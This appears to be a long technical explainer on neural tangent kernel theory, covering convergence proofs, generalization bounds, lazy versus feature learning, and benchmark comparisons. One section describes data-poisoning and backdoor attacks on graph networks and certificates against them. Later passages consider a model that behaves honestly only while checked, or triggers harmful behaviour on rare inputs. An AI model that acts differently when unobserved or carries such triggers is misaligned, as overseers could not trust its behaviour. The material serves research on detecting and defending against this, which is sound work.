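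$$m\ \ge\ C\,\frac{n^6}{\lambda_0^4\,\delta^3}$$

for some constant $C$. The same condition suffices for ordinary gradient descent with small enough steps, and training both layers together adds only a logarithmic factor.

A month later, *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (Allen-Zhu, Li and Song, 2018) extended the guarantee to deep ReLU networks and stochastic gradient descent. It requires the width to be polynomial in the number of examples, the number of layers and the inverse of the smallest distance between two training inputs. The proof shows that the loss is almost convex in a sufficiently large region around the random starting point. The guarantee also covers convolutional networks, residual networks (which add shortcuts between layers) and loss functions used for classification.

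These theorems answered a question that had been open for years. In the lecture notes *Neural Tangent Kernels*, Sutherland (2024) reports knowing of no other kind of proof that gradient descent works in nonlinear deep networks. But the theorems assume almost nothing about the labels except that they are not too large, so they apply equally to photographs with their true labels and to the random labels in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. They therefore help explain why a network can memorize noise, but cannot explain why it does well on new photographs.

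### A width of $10^{28}$ neurons

For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the factor $n^6$ alone is about $1.6\times10^{28}$. In Du and colleagues' setting, every diagonal entry of the kernel matrix is ½, so $\lambda_0$ cannot exceed ½ and $1/\lambda_0^4$ is at least 16. Allowing a 10% chance of failure multiplies the required width by another 1,000. The total is at least $2.5\times10^{32}$ neurons, before multiplying by the constant $C$.

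Near-duplicate training inputs make the factor $1/\lambda_0^4$ even larger. If two inputs are only 1° apart, the kernel hardly distinguishes them, so $\lambda_0$ is below 0.003 and the factor exceeds $10^{10}$.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Zhang and colleagues' network, with about 1.65 million parameters, fitted all 50,000 images. Du and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 random points with random labels, for which $n^6$ is $10^{18}$. In wider networks, as the proof predicts, the error fell faster, fewer neurons switched, and the weights stayed closer to their starting values.

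Much of the excess width comes from the method of proof. Du and colleagues used only the simplest probability inequalities to keep the argument clean, and expected sharper ones to reduce the width. They pointed to Soudry and Carmon's earlier result that every differentiable local minimum has zero training error when $m$ is at least $n$ divided by the number of input values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so 17 neurons would satisfy this condition. However, the result does not show that gradient descent reaches such a minimum. Allen-Zhu and colleagues also acknowledged that their polynomials were too large for practical use, and attributed this to a worst-case treatment of the kink in the ReLU.

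Later proofs greatly reduced the required width, in some cases to about $n^2$. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, that is still 2.5 billion neurons per layer.

However sharp the inequalities are, a guarantee that depends on $\lambda_0$ weakens as the training inputs cover the space better, because the inputs get closer together and $\lambda_0$ tends to zero. *Approximation Results for Gradient Flow Trained Neural Networks* (Welper, 2024) replaced the eigenvalue condition with the assumption that the target function is smooth. Its theorem bounds the error over the whole range of inputs, here a sphere, instead of only at the training points. The set-up is more artificial, however, because gradient flow trains only a single layer and has access to the target everywhere. The proof also relies on a property of the kernel that Welper checked only numerically for the smooth neurons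 used. The guaranteed accuracy improves with width more slowly than that of classical methods such as splines.

### From training error to test error

*Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2023) explains that under conditions like those above, a network stays close to its linearized version at a random test point as well as on the training examples. A bound on the test error of kernel regression is then nearly a bound on the network's test error.

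One family of bounds depends on how far training has to move the parameters. Gradient flow on the linearized network ends at the solution closest to its starting point, among all those that fit the data. If the outputs start at zero, the squared distance is

$$y^{\top}K^{-1}y=\sum_i\frac{(\text{size of the labels along eigenmode } i)^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

The weights move less to fit labels that lie mostly along fast eigenmodes than to fit labels along slow ones. In the earlier example with eigenvalues 3 and 1, the squared distance they move is $2/3$ when both training inputs have the label 1, and 2 when the labels are 1 and −1.

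Classical theory bounds the generalization gap for a class of linear models whose parameters stay within a given distance of their initial values. Here, this gives a gap of order $\sqrt{y^{\top}K^{-1}y/n}$. Arora, Du and co-authors proved a bound of this form in 2019 for wide networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. It assumes that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution, and that the labels and the loss are bounded.

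This bound depends on the labels, unlike the bounds that Zhang and colleagues' experiment ruled out. For random labels of ±1, the average of $y^{\top}K^{-1}y$ is $\sum_i 1/\lambda_i$. If the diagonal entries of the kernel matrix are 2, this sum is at least $n/2$, so the bound does not shrink as the number of examples $n$ grows. For labels that follow the fast eigenmodes, the bound shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$.

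However, whether the distance is short depends on the kernel as well as the task. Sutherland cites a result by Yehudai and Shamir on learning a single ReLU neuron with a bias term. A kernel method needs a norm that grows exponentially with the input dimension, which makes the bound useless, but gradient descent on a network can learn the same function from a moderate number of examples.

Theorists are still proving bounds for this regime. *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (El Khoury, Vaiter and colleagues, 2026) studies a problem in which the solution of one regression feeds into another. It derives explicit error rates in terms of the number of samples for wide ReLU networks with early stopping. The analysis assumes independent samples, bounded targets, and inputs from a bounded region with no extreme concentration of probability. In the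 paper's experiments outside the regime the theorem covers, the networks learned features and performed better.

Bounds give a ceiling, and the actual error may be far below it. Canatar and colleagues in 2021 and Simon and colleagues in 2023 derived formulas for the test error itself, averaged over random training sets. They use eigenmodes defined over the whole distribution of inputs, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. For $n$ examples without noise, one first finds the number $\kappa$ that solves

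$$\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa}=n.$$

Kernel regression then recovers, on average, a fraction $L_i=\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\kappa)$ of the target's component along eigenmode $i$. These fractions add up to $n$, so the examples act like a budget that the eigenmodes share, with the largest eigenvalues served first. If $v_i$ is the size of the target along eigenmode $i$, the predicted mean squared error is

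$$\frac{n}{n-\sum_i L_i^2}\,\sum_i(1-L_i)^2\,v_i^2.$$

Suppose a kernel has 10 eigenmodes with eigenvalue 1 and 1,000 with eigenvalue 0.001, and there are 100 training examples. Then $\kappa$ is about 0.01, and the learner recovers 99% of the target's component along each large eigenmode but only 9% along each small one. For a target of total squared size 1 that lies entirely in the large eigenmodes, the predicted test error is about 0.0001. If the target lies entirely in the small ones, the predicted test error is about 1.01, slightly worse than always predicting zero, even though the training error is zero in both cases.

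The derivations treat the kernel's features as if they were well-behaved random numbers, such as Gaussian ones. Misiakiewicz and Montanari note that the features of actual kernels do not meet the conditions of the simplest proofs, but the resulting predictions are correct for them anyway. A more basic limit is that the formula needs the target function as an input. Researchers can use it to predict which functions a wide network would learn easily, but not to confirm that a network has learned the intended function when nobody can write that function down.

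### Certificates against poisoned training data

A group at the Technical University of Munich came closest to delivering a safety certificate. They studied data poisoning, in which an attacker alters part of the training data so that the trained model makes mistakes. Retraining the model to check it against each possible attack is impractical, because the number of possible attacks is enormous or infinite. If a formula gives the outcome of training, an algorithm can search over the attacks directly.

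Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, did this for graph neural networks. These networks classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations, using the features of each node and its neighbours. The attacker may change the features of a chosen share of the nodes, each by a limited amount, but not the labels or the links. In a backdoor attack, the attacker may also alter the node to be classified.

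The certificate relies on the known result that an infinitely wide network trained with a suitable loss makes the same predictions as a support vector machine (an older kind of classifier) that uses the network's tangent kernel. The solution of a support vector machine satisfies a short list of explicit conditions. Gosch and colleagues replaced the training run with these conditions and turned the search for the worst attack into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Standard software can solve small problems of this type. A prediction is certified if even the worst attack leaves it unchanged.

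The method was tested on graphs including a two-class version of Cora-ML, with 1,235 papers, and a two-class graph of 4,660 Wikipedia articles, each with 20 labelled nodes. It certified some correct predictions even when the attacker could alter the features of every labelled node. In this setting, all the graph networks had higher certified accuracy than a plain network that ignored the links. The guarantees are conservative because the method bounds each entry of the kernel separately, which allows for combinations that no real attack could produce. Comparison with actual attacks showed that this weakens the guarantees slightly for small changes and more for large ones.

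*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) removed this slack for an attacker who flips training labels but leaves the features alone. Flipping a label does not change the kernel, so the program can represent the attack exactly. On two-class Cora-ML, with one of the 20 training labels (5%) flipped, a graph network called APPNP had a certified accuracy of 79.1%, meaning that it provably classified this share of nodes correctly whichever label was flipped. The figure was 52.8% for GraphSAGE, another graph network, and 22.7% for the plain network. With four flipped labels, the method could not certify any predictions for any of these networks.

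An attacker who can poison the data only once has to choose one set of flips for all the test nodes together. Sabanayagam and colleagues also computed how many predictions stay the same in this case, whether or not they are correct. The results for a graph convolutional network, a standard design, were:

| Dataset (two classes) | 5% of labels flipped | 10% flipped | 15% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
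| Cora-ML | 86.4% | 55.6% | 46.8% |
| Citeseer | 65.6% | 50.0% | 41.6% |
| Synthetic graph | 85.7% | 67.0% | 48.0% |

These guarantees are strong, but they cover only small problems. The program needs three binary variables for each labelled node, and the time to solve it can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Twenty labels need 60 variables, and the 50,000 labels of CIFAR-10 would need 150,000. The reported figures also apply to the infinite-width limit, because the experiments used the support vector machine. The outputs of a network of finite width $m$ differ from those of the support vector machine by order $\ln m/\sqrt m$ with high probability, so the certificate applies to the network only if it is wide enough.

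By 2026, part of the same group had a competing method that needs no theory of training. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) divide the labels among many networks, which then vote on the class. Each label goes to only one network, so flipping it can change only one vote. If the winning class leads by 11 votes, five flips cannot overturn it. Labels on graphs are scarce, so each network first adds labels it has predicted to its small share.

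On two-class Cora-ML, voting achieved a certified accuracy of 66.5% with 5% of the labels flipped, compared with 68.7% for the kernel method. With 10% flipped, voting was ahead by 36.2% to 32.6%. It also ran on a graph of 169,343 nodes, whereas the kernel method is practical only for two-class tasks with about 20 to 40 labels. For images, an earlier voting scheme had already certified 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 392 labels flipped. The kernel method still has the advantage of giving the exact worst case for a single architecture, which lets researchers compare designs. Voting is more practical for someone who only wants a protected classifier, and its guarantee holds for networks of ordinary width.

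### Goals in new situations

None of these guarantees establishes which goal a model would pursue in a situation unlike its training. Zero training error is compatible with every goal that produces the right training answers. A low average error on the training distribution can hide rare failures. If one input in a million triggers harmful behaviour, and the loss on any input is at most 1, that behaviour adds at most a millionth to the average. A poisoning certificate shows that a limited attack on the training data would not have changed a prediction, but not that the prediction was right, so a model that learned a bad goal from clean data could still pass.

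The infinite-width solution goes further than the guarantees in one respect, since it specifies which function training selects from the many that fit the data. For example, a network with the two-layer ReLU kernel might be trained on a single example, labelled 1, in which an assistant gives an honest answer while someone is checking. If removing the signs of checking turns the input by 35°, the trained network's output averages 0.75 over random initializations. If it turns the input by 90°, the average is 0.16. For an input opposite to the training example, the kernel is zero, so training leaves the network's random initial output unchanged.

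So we can use the theory to determine whether the honest behaviour carries over, but the answer depends on how similar the two inputs are under a kernel that existed before training, not on what honesty means. Inspecting such a network's hidden layer for signs of a goal would not help either, because training hardly changes the hidden neurons.

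## Why does the lazy limit leave hidden features unchanged?

The hidden neurons barely change because the sum over neurons is multiplied by $1/\sqrt m$. In the earlier estimate, each weight moves by only about $1/\sqrt m$, so each neuron's response $\sigma(w_j\cdot x)$ also changes by only about $1/\sqrt m$. Multiplying by the factor turns this into a change of about $1/m$ in the output, and $m$ such changes together are enough to fit a label.

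To start responding to a new feature, such as a curve in an image or an element of grammar, a neuron has to change its response by an amount of order 1, meaning one that does not shrink as the network gets wider. If all $m$ neurons changed this much in a coordinated way, the output would change by about $\sqrt m$, or 100 in a network of 10,000 neurons. The labels are usually around 1 in size, so the error and its gradient vanish long before the neurons change that much.

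The same count explains why the linearized network is a good approximation. For each neuron, the curvature of $\sigma$ adds a term proportional to the square of the neuron's movement, which is of order $1/m$. After multiplying by the factor $1/\sqrt m$ in front and summing over $m$ neurons, these terms contribute order $1/\sqrt m$ to the output, while the linear terms contribute order 1.

In a deep network, a neuron in a middle layer changes less than the output, although both are sums over the layer below, because the error signal reaching the neuron is weaker. The output depends on each neuron in the last hidden layer through a weight multiplied by $1/\sqrt m$, so the gradient for that neuron is of order $1/\sqrt m$. The $m$ weights feeding into the neuron then move by about $1/m$ each, and together they change its input by about $1/\sqrt m$.

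### Output scale as the cause

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, named this behaviour lazy training and showed that width as such does not cause it. Training is lazy if the loss falls substantially while the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters hardly change. Chizat and colleagues compared the two effects for one small step of gradient descent. Write $f_0$ for the initial outputs, $y$ for the labels, and $\|f_0'\|$ and $\|f_0''\|$ for the sizes of the outputs' first and second derivatives. With squared loss and learning rate $\eta$, the step lowers the loss by a fraction of about $\eta\|f_0'\|^2$, up to a constant, and changes the derivatives by a fraction of at most about $\eta\|f_0-y\|\,\|f_0''\|$. Training is therefore lazy if the ratio of these numbers is small:

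$$\rho=\|f_0-y\|\,\frac{\|f_0''\|}{\|f_0'\|^2}\ll 1.$$

Now multiply the model's output by a constant $\alpha$. Both derivatives grow by the factor $\alpha$, but the first derivative enters as a square, so

$$\rho=\frac1\alpha\,\|\alpha f_0-y\|\,\frac{\|f_0''\|}{\|f_0'\|^2}.$$

If $f_0=0$, the ratio shrinks in proportion to $1/\alpha$, and the width does not appear anywhere.

A model with a single parameter $w$ shows the effect. Its output is $\alpha(w^2-1)$, and the label is 1. Training starts at $w=1$, where the output is 0. With $\alpha=1$, fitting the label moves $w$ to about 1.41, and the slope of the output grows by 41%. With $\alpha=100$, $w$ moves only to about 1.005, and the slope grows by 0.5%. The criterion gives $\rho=1/(2\alpha)$, which is 0.5 for $\alpha=1$ and 0.005 for $\alpha=100$.

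The initial output has to be near zero because a large $\alpha$ would otherwise magnify it. Suppose the model is $\alpha w^2$, again starting from $w=1$. With $\alpha=100$, the output starts at 100 and must drop to 1, so $w$ falls to 0.1 and the slope falls by 90%. In the formula, $\|\alpha f_0-y\|$ now grows with $\alpha$ and cancels the factor $1/\alpha$. Chizat and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the initial output from the model, which leaves its derivatives unchanged, or by pairing each neuron with a copy whose output weight has the opposite sign.

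"On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming" multiplies a model's output by a scale factor $\alpha$ and divides the loss by $\alpha^2$, so that a larger $\alpha$ does not also speed up training. It proves that if the initial output is zero, then over any fixed training time the parameters move by an amount of order $1/\alpha$, and the model's outputs differ from those of its linearized version by the same order. The theorem applies to essentially any model with smoothly varying derivatives, not only neural networks. With squared loss and enough parameters to fit every label, the agreement holds however long training continues, and the error falls exponentially. Many models can therefore achieve the kind of fast convergence that Du and colleagues proved for very wide networks, but they become linear methods when they do. In one illustration, a network with only 20 neurons became lazy when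 its initial weights were large.

Width matters because it can raise the scale without anyone intending it. For a network with one hidden layer and a factor $\alpha(m)$ in front of the sum, Chizat and colleagues showed that the average of $\rho$ is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt m}+\frac{1}{m\,\alpha(m)}.$$

With $\alpha(m)=1/\sqrt m$, both terms go to zero as the network gets wider. The neurons could jointly produce an output of order $\sqrt m$, but their random signs keep the initial output at order 1. With $\alpha(m)=1/m$, which is the mean-field scaling, the last term stays at 1 at any width. Each neuron then moves a distance of order 1, compared with $1/\sqrt m$ in the lazy case, according to a table in Chizat's talk *Theories of Neural Networks Training* (2019).

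The standard initialization for deep networks gives each layer's weights a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs per neuron, and it leads to lazy training as all the layers widen. Chizat and colleagues note that very large networks with more than two layers practically need this initialization, because the gradients would otherwise explode or vanish at the start of training. They accept that extremely wide networks are lazy, but argue from experiments with image classifiers that the networks that perform well are far from this limit.

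### What pretraining can pass on

Developers usually pretrain a network on a large dataset and then fine-tune it on a task with less data. In the lazy limit, both stages use the same kernel. If pretraining has produced the function $f_{\text{pre}}$, then fine-tuning on new inputs with labels $y$ gives

$$f(x)=f_{\text{pre}}(x)+k(x)^{\top}K^{-1}\big(y-f_{\text{pre}}\big),$$

where $f_{\text{pre}}$ without an argument stands for the pretrained outputs on the new training inputs. The kernel values in $k(x)$ and $K$ are the same as for a network that has never seen any data. Pretraining changes the function from which the regression starts, but cannot improve the notion of similarity that the regression uses.

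The inputs A and B from the earlier example, where the kernel is 2 between each input and itself and 1 between the two, show how limited this is. Pretraining on A with label 1 produces, on average over random initializations, an output of 1 on A and 0.5 on B. Suppose the new task has a training label only for B, and the network is tested on A. If the correct answers match those outputs, the pretrained network predicts 1 on A, which is correct, while a fresh network predicts 0.25. But if the new task reverses the correct answers to −1 and −0.5, the pretrained network predicts 0.5 on A and the fresh one predicts −0.25, so pretraining has doubled the error from 0.75 to 1.5. A network with a useful hidden feature could adapt to the reversal by changing the sign of an output weight.

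Yang and Hu (2021), in *Tensor Programs IV*, showed that the standard parametrization, like this one, has no infinite-width limit that learns features. They consider feature learning crucial for pretraining and transfer, and give the language model BERT as an example.

### Could combinations of neurons still change?

Alignment researchers debated this limitation in 2021 under a forum post called *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features*. (GP refers to the Gaussian process of the untrained network.) The post described infinite-width models as a great advance but argued that they could not explain how neurons come to represent parts of a task. A car detector, for example, would already have to exist in the random network. The post also claimed that these models cannot do transfer learning at all.

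John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, asked why the reason the output changes does not also apply to the hidden neurons. The author replied that the gradient weakens as it passes back through the layers. Wentworth objected that this covered only one step of gradient descent, but accepted the point when the author referred him to the proof by Jacot and colleagues, which holds for any number of steps. He still doubted that this meant the features were unchanged, because researchers who inspect networks often look for features in weighted combinations of neurons, and a combination might change even if no single neuron does.

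Some combinations of hidden responses do change, including the output. The output weights the responses by $a_j/\sqrt m$, and training shifts each response in a direction that depends on the sign of $a_j$, so the small shifts add up to order 1. In a combination with unrelated random weights of the same size, the shifts mostly cancel, and the total change is only about $1/\sqrt m$. The author conceded that some combinations change by a finite amount, but disputed Wentworth's claim that most do. The kernel stays fixed in any case, because it is an average over all $m$ neurons and a few changed combinations don't affect that average in the limit.

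Wentworth also pointed out that a fixed kernel does not rule out transfer, because training on the new task starts from a different function. The author admitted to having been "a bit careless" and settled on a weaker claim, that the kernel does "the minimal amount of transfer learning possible". Two tasks involving eyes would help each other only if eyes correlated with the answer in the same way in both.

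Wentworth found a study that seemed to show transfer with a tangent kernel. The author read it and found that its networks had already undergone ordinary training, so their kernels reflected learned features. The author also cited experiments in which trained networks beat the kernels they started with, by a larger margin on harder tasks. Wentworth said this moved him moderately towards the post's conclusion. Neither had a direct test of transfer in the lazy limit.

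Wentworth wondered whether ordinary networks should stop learning features as developers scale them up. The author thought not, because developers usually add layers as well as width, and a network approaches a fixed kernel only if the ratio of depth to width goes to zero. Another commenter suggested that a large enough random network might already contain a neuron that detects cars. The author agreed, but expected such neurons to be so rare that they would hardly affect the kernel.

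### The cost in data

Another objection in the same discussion was that new features are unnecessary because the kernel's fixed features can already approximate any function. The author agreed for inputs of a fixed dimension, but suspected that some simple functions would take far too many examples to learn. The author thought a good theory of this might have to let the input dimension grow with the number of examples.

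Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) had already proved in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* that, for inputs spread evenly over a sphere in $d$ dimensions, a method based on a rotation-invariant kernel needs on the order of $d^k$ examples to learn the degree-$k$ part of a target function. For such inputs, a rotation-invariant kernel depends only on the angle between two inputs. The tangent kernel of a fully connected network has this property at any depth if the initial weights are independent Gaussian numbers. For a cubic function of 1,000 input values, $d^k$ is on the order of $10^9$ examples.

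The reason is that the kernel treats all directions alike. Every cubic pattern has the same eigenvalue, so the patterns have to share the examples equally, and in 1,000 dimensions there are about 167 million independent cubic patterns. It does not help if the target is simple. The function $x_1^3-3x_1$ depends on only one of the input values, yet the kernel does no better than always predicting zero until it has on the order of $d^3$ examples. (The term $-3x_1$ removes the part that a straight line could fit.)

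The function itself is not that hard to learn. Montanari and Wang (2026) note in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* that, for targets of this kind, linear regression on suitably transformed labels can locate the relevant direction with a number of examples proportional to $d$. Ghorbani and colleagues cite a proof that gradient descent can learn a single-neuron target from about $d\log d$ examples, which is roughly 7,000 for $d=1{,}000$, up to a constant factor. The proof places technical conditions on the nonlinearity, and the trained network is a single neuron of the same type as the target. With a rotation-invariant kernel, however, the error stays above a fixed positive level for any number of examples polynomial in $d$.

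Later theorems cover a wider class of targets. Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, studied polynomials of degree $p$ that depend on only $r$ directions of a $d$-dimensional Gaussian input. They proved that a two-layer ReLU network can learn such a target from on the order of $d^2r+dr^p$ examples. For a cubic that depends on one direction out of 1,000, this is about a million instead of a billion.

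Their training procedure is the opposite of lazy. It first subtracts an estimate of the labels' linear part, then takes one very large gradient step on the hidden weights. The step includes enough weight decay (a pull towards zero) to erase the initial weights, so the new hidden weights come entirely from the gradient. The procedure then draws new random biases and trains only the output weights.

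The theorem also requires the matrix of the target's second derivatives, averaged over all inputs, to have rank $r$, so that its columns span every relevant direction. The cubic $x_1^3-3x_1$ does not meet this condition because its second derivative, $6x_1$, averages to zero. Adding $x_1^2$ to the cubic would satisfy it. Damian and colleagues argued heuristically that without the condition, there are targets for which any network trained by gradient descent needs at least $d^{p/2}$ examples.

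*Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reduced the requirement to about $d$ examples, which is the best possible apart from factors that grow more slowly than any power of $d$. Early in training, each neuron's weights change as if repeatedly multiplied by a matrix whose largest eigenvalues belong to the relevant directions. In the proof, hidden-layer training stops after enough steps to reduce the noise in the weights, but before every neuron turns towards the most dominant direction.

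This result again assumes Gaussian inputs, a polynomial target and separate training of the two layers. The loss function must make every relevant direction visible in the data's second-order statistics, though researchers can choose the loss to suit the target. The theorem excludes targets with a staircase structure, where the network can detect some directions only after learning others.

Features learned this way also carry over to new tasks. Damian and colleagues proved that after pretraining on one target, a network can learn another polynomial in the same $r$ directions by retraining only its output weights. The retraining takes on the order of $r^p$ examples, however large $d$ is.

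Kernels perform more like networks when the inputs have the same low-dimensional structure as the target. *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2020) lets the inputs vary more along the $d_0$ relevant directions than along the others. The number of examples the kernel needs then depends on an effective dimension, the larger of $d_0$ and $d/r$, where $r$ is the variance along the relevant directions divided by the variance along the others. If 10 of 1,000 directions are relevant and have 100 times the variance of the rest, the effective dimension is 10, and the kernel needs on the order of 1,000 examples to learn a cubic target.

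Images resemble this case because their coarse, low-frequency patterns account for most of the variation and largely determine the label. On a standard set of small clothing images, kernels were about as accurate as networks until Ghorbani and colleagues added high-frequency noise, which reduced the kernels' accuracy much more than the networks'. A kernel may therefore do well on a familiar benchmark because of the data. The $d^k$ bound also does not apply to convolutional networks, whose kernels are not rotation-invariant.

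### When does a representation form?

For alignment, the lack of learned representations is a more serious problem than the extra data. Alignment researchers want to know when a model comes to represent a goal, a deception or its own situation, such as being tested. They cannot learn this from the lazy limit. Two networks that start from the same weights, one trained on honest answers and the other on the opposite labels, have the same hidden responses in the limit. Researchers often test what a network represents by training a simple classifier, called a probe, on its hidden responses. In this limit, a probe would work equally well on both networks and on the untrained one.

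The theory's predictions of the outputs do not help explain how networks learn features. The errors shrink smoothly at fixed rates, and the network never begins to represent anything new.

A theory in which neurons move can identify such a point, at least in a simple case. Montanari and Wang analysed small two-layer networks trained on $\delta d$ examples, each with $d$ input values. For a single neuron learning the square of one hidden direction, they predicted that training finds the direction only if $\delta$ is above about 6.0. Simulations with up to 4,000 input values agreed well with this prediction. The best efficient methods need only $\delta=0.5$, so this network needs about twelve times as much data as they do.

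Above the threshold, the neuron learns the hidden direction after a delay. In a run with 5,000 input values and 87,500 examples, the training loss fell while the test loss stayed near its initial value, and only later did the neuron turn towards the hidden direction. Montanari and Wang trace this delayed generalization, known as grokking, to the curvature of the loss. With enough data, early training leads to a point where the loss curves downward towards the hidden direction. They proved that this curvature appears at the threshold, but that it drives the later learning is a hypothesis supported by simulations.

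In this problem, the experimenters choose the hidden direction, so they can measure exactly when the neuron's weights align with it. But nobody can yet write down the direction that would correspond to a goal or an intention to deceive.

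## How far do real networks depart from their kernels?

Theorems about cubic targets on a sphere leave open how much accuracy a fixed kernel loses on real photographs or text. Several groups measured this between 2019 and 2022, mostly with small image classifiers, and their numbers are history by the standards of 2026. Newer tests from 2024 and 2025 used a small language model and simulated data. In all of these experiments the networks start from random weights. (Fine-tuning a pretrained network can stay closer to linear.)

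### Exact kernels on photographs

In 2019, Arora and colleagues used their exact algorithm to compare convolutional networks with their own infinite-width kernels on CIFAR-10. The networks had 1,024 channels per layer, a channel being the convolutional counterpart of a neuron. For a fair comparison, they trained without the usual aids, such as data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. Some of the networks ended with global average pooling, which averages each channel over all positions in the image before the final layer. The test accuracies were:

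| Layers | Network, no pooling | Kernel, no pooling | Network, pooling | Kernel, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.0% | 64.5% | 63.8% | 70.5% |
| 4 | 60.2% | 65.5% | 80.9% | 75.9% |
| 6 | 64.1% | 66.0% | 83.8% | 76.7% |
| 11 | 69.5% | 65.9% | 82.9% | 77.4% |
| 21 | 75.6% | 64.1% | 83.3% | 77.1% |

The best kernel reached 77.4% accuracy, about 10 points above any earlier fixed-kernel method and 5 to 6 points below the matching network. Shallow kernels often did better than shallow networks. But extra layers raised the accuracy of the networks without pooling by almost 16 points and did not improve their kernels.

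A year later, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, also varied how they trained the networks. Plain training used a small learning rate and no regularization, as the theory assumes. Tuned training added weight decay, larger learning rates and early stopping, all of which weaken the link to the kernel. For networks in the parametrization that the theory uses, the CIFAR-10 accuracies were:

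| Architecture | Network, plain training | Network, tuned training | Infinite-width NTK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 46.2% | 55.4% | 58.3% |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 60.7% | 77.5% | 66.8% |
| Convolutional, pooling | 80.6% | 82.4% | 77.0% |

The fully connected kernel did better than its network even after tuning. Most of this gap came from the network's random initialization. The kernel predicts the average over initializations. When Lee and colleagues averaged the outputs of 64 fully connected networks, accuracy rose to about 58%, the same as the kernel's. Averaging the outputs of convolutional networks with pooling widened their lead over their kernel.

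Lee and colleagues also found that the NNGP kernel, which corresponds to training only the output weights, usually did slightly better than the NTK. With pooling, the NNGP kernel reached 78.0% accuracy. Lazy training of the hidden weights therefore gave no advantage on these images.

Better data preparation narrowed the gap. Lee and colleagues list an accuracy of 79.7% for a 2019 kernel by Zhiyuan Li and colleagues, who doubled the training set with mirror images. Lee's group reached 83.2% with whitening, which brings the variation of fine patterns in the images closer to that of coarse ones. Averaging 32 kernel predictors, each fitted to differently shifted and mirrored images, raised the NTK to 83.7% and the NNGP kernel to 84.8%. A tuned network with the same kind of augmentation reached 86.7%. Another group's kernel reached 89.8%, but it corresponds to no finite network, and the group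 had tuned it on the test images.

### The cost of an n by n matrix

As datasets grew, kernels also began to require heavy computation much sooner than networks did. For $n$ training images, the number of kernel values grows as $n^2$ and the work of solving the equations as $n^3$, so ten times as many images mean 100 times as many values and 1,000 times as much work.

Pooling also makes each kernel value slow to compute, because the algorithm has to compare every position in one image with every position in the other. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 positions, so each pair of images takes about a million comparisons per layer. For the whole dataset of 60,000 images, Lee and colleagues had to fill a matrix with about 60 million rows and columns, which typically took 1,200 hours of GPU time.

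Rounding error is another limitation. The eigenvalues of the pooling kernel shrink so quickly that, with about 10,000 images, the smallest fall below the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic. Lee and colleagues needed 64-bit arithmetic to compare the kernels accurately.

The empirical NTK of a finite network takes a lot of memory, because a classifier with ten outputs has a ten-by-ten block of kernel values for each pair of images. *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) puts the memory for all of CIFAR-10 at more than 1.8 terabytes, or about 18 gigabytes with its approximation, which keeps one value per pair. Even with the full dataset, the approximate kernels of finite networks were less accurate than the infinite-width kernels of fully connected and fully convolutional networks.

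### Networks forced to be lazy

An experimenter can scale up an ordinary network's output until training becomes lazy, rather than computing a kernel. Chizat and colleagues did this in 2019 with VGG-11, a widely used image classifier, raising the output scale $\alpha$ from 1 (ordinary training) to $10^7$. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell substantially as $\alpha$ grew, then levelled off. At large $\alpha$, almost the same neurons were active on the same images before and after training, which indicates that the network had become nearly linear.

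Chizat and colleagues then made the lazy networks seven or eight times wider to improve their accuracy. Lazy training still reduced the test accuracy of VGG-11 from 89.7% to 61.7%, and that of a residual network from 91.0% to 56.7%. Other methods with fixed features had reached 82% to 84% on the same dataset.

These losses of 28 and 34 points overstate how much accuracy a network loses when its kernel is fixed, because the lazy networks had not finished learning. They classified only 61% and 55% of their training images correctly. Their kernels had such a wide range of eigenvalues that the eigenmodes with small eigenvalues hardly changed during training. Lee and colleagues had the same problem with a linearized pooling network. After more than 10 million steps, it fitted less than 90% of the training images and classified about 70% of the test images correctly, whereas the exact infinite-width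 kernel reached 77%.

Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019) mapped the boundary between lazy training and feature learning in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*. Their networks had the usual factor $1/\sqrt m$ in front of the last sum and an extra output scale $\alpha$, which they varied over 11 orders of magnitude. The main tests used fully connected networks with three hidden layers and 10,000 small images of clothing, divided into two groups. The curves of rescaled test error against $\alpha\sqrt m$ coincided for different widths.

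The boundary lay where $\alpha\sqrt m$ is about 1. This is the mean-field scaling, because the two factors then multiply to about $1/m$. There, the change in the kernel during training was about as large as the initial kernel. For larger $\alpha\sqrt m$, the change shrank in proportion to $1/(\alpha\sqrt m)$, and the test error approached that of the kernel frozen at initialization.

Geiger and colleagues found that fully connected networks did better with lazy training than with feature learning on handwritten digits, handwritten letters, clothing and CIFAR-10. A convolutional network did better with feature learning on CIFAR-10, but the result on clothing was unclear. Feature learning also helped a fully connected network slightly after they reduced the digit images to their ten main directions of variation. Each task had only two classes and 10,000 training images. The size of the training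 set matters because the advantage of feature learning can grow with the amount of data.

### When does the kernel change?

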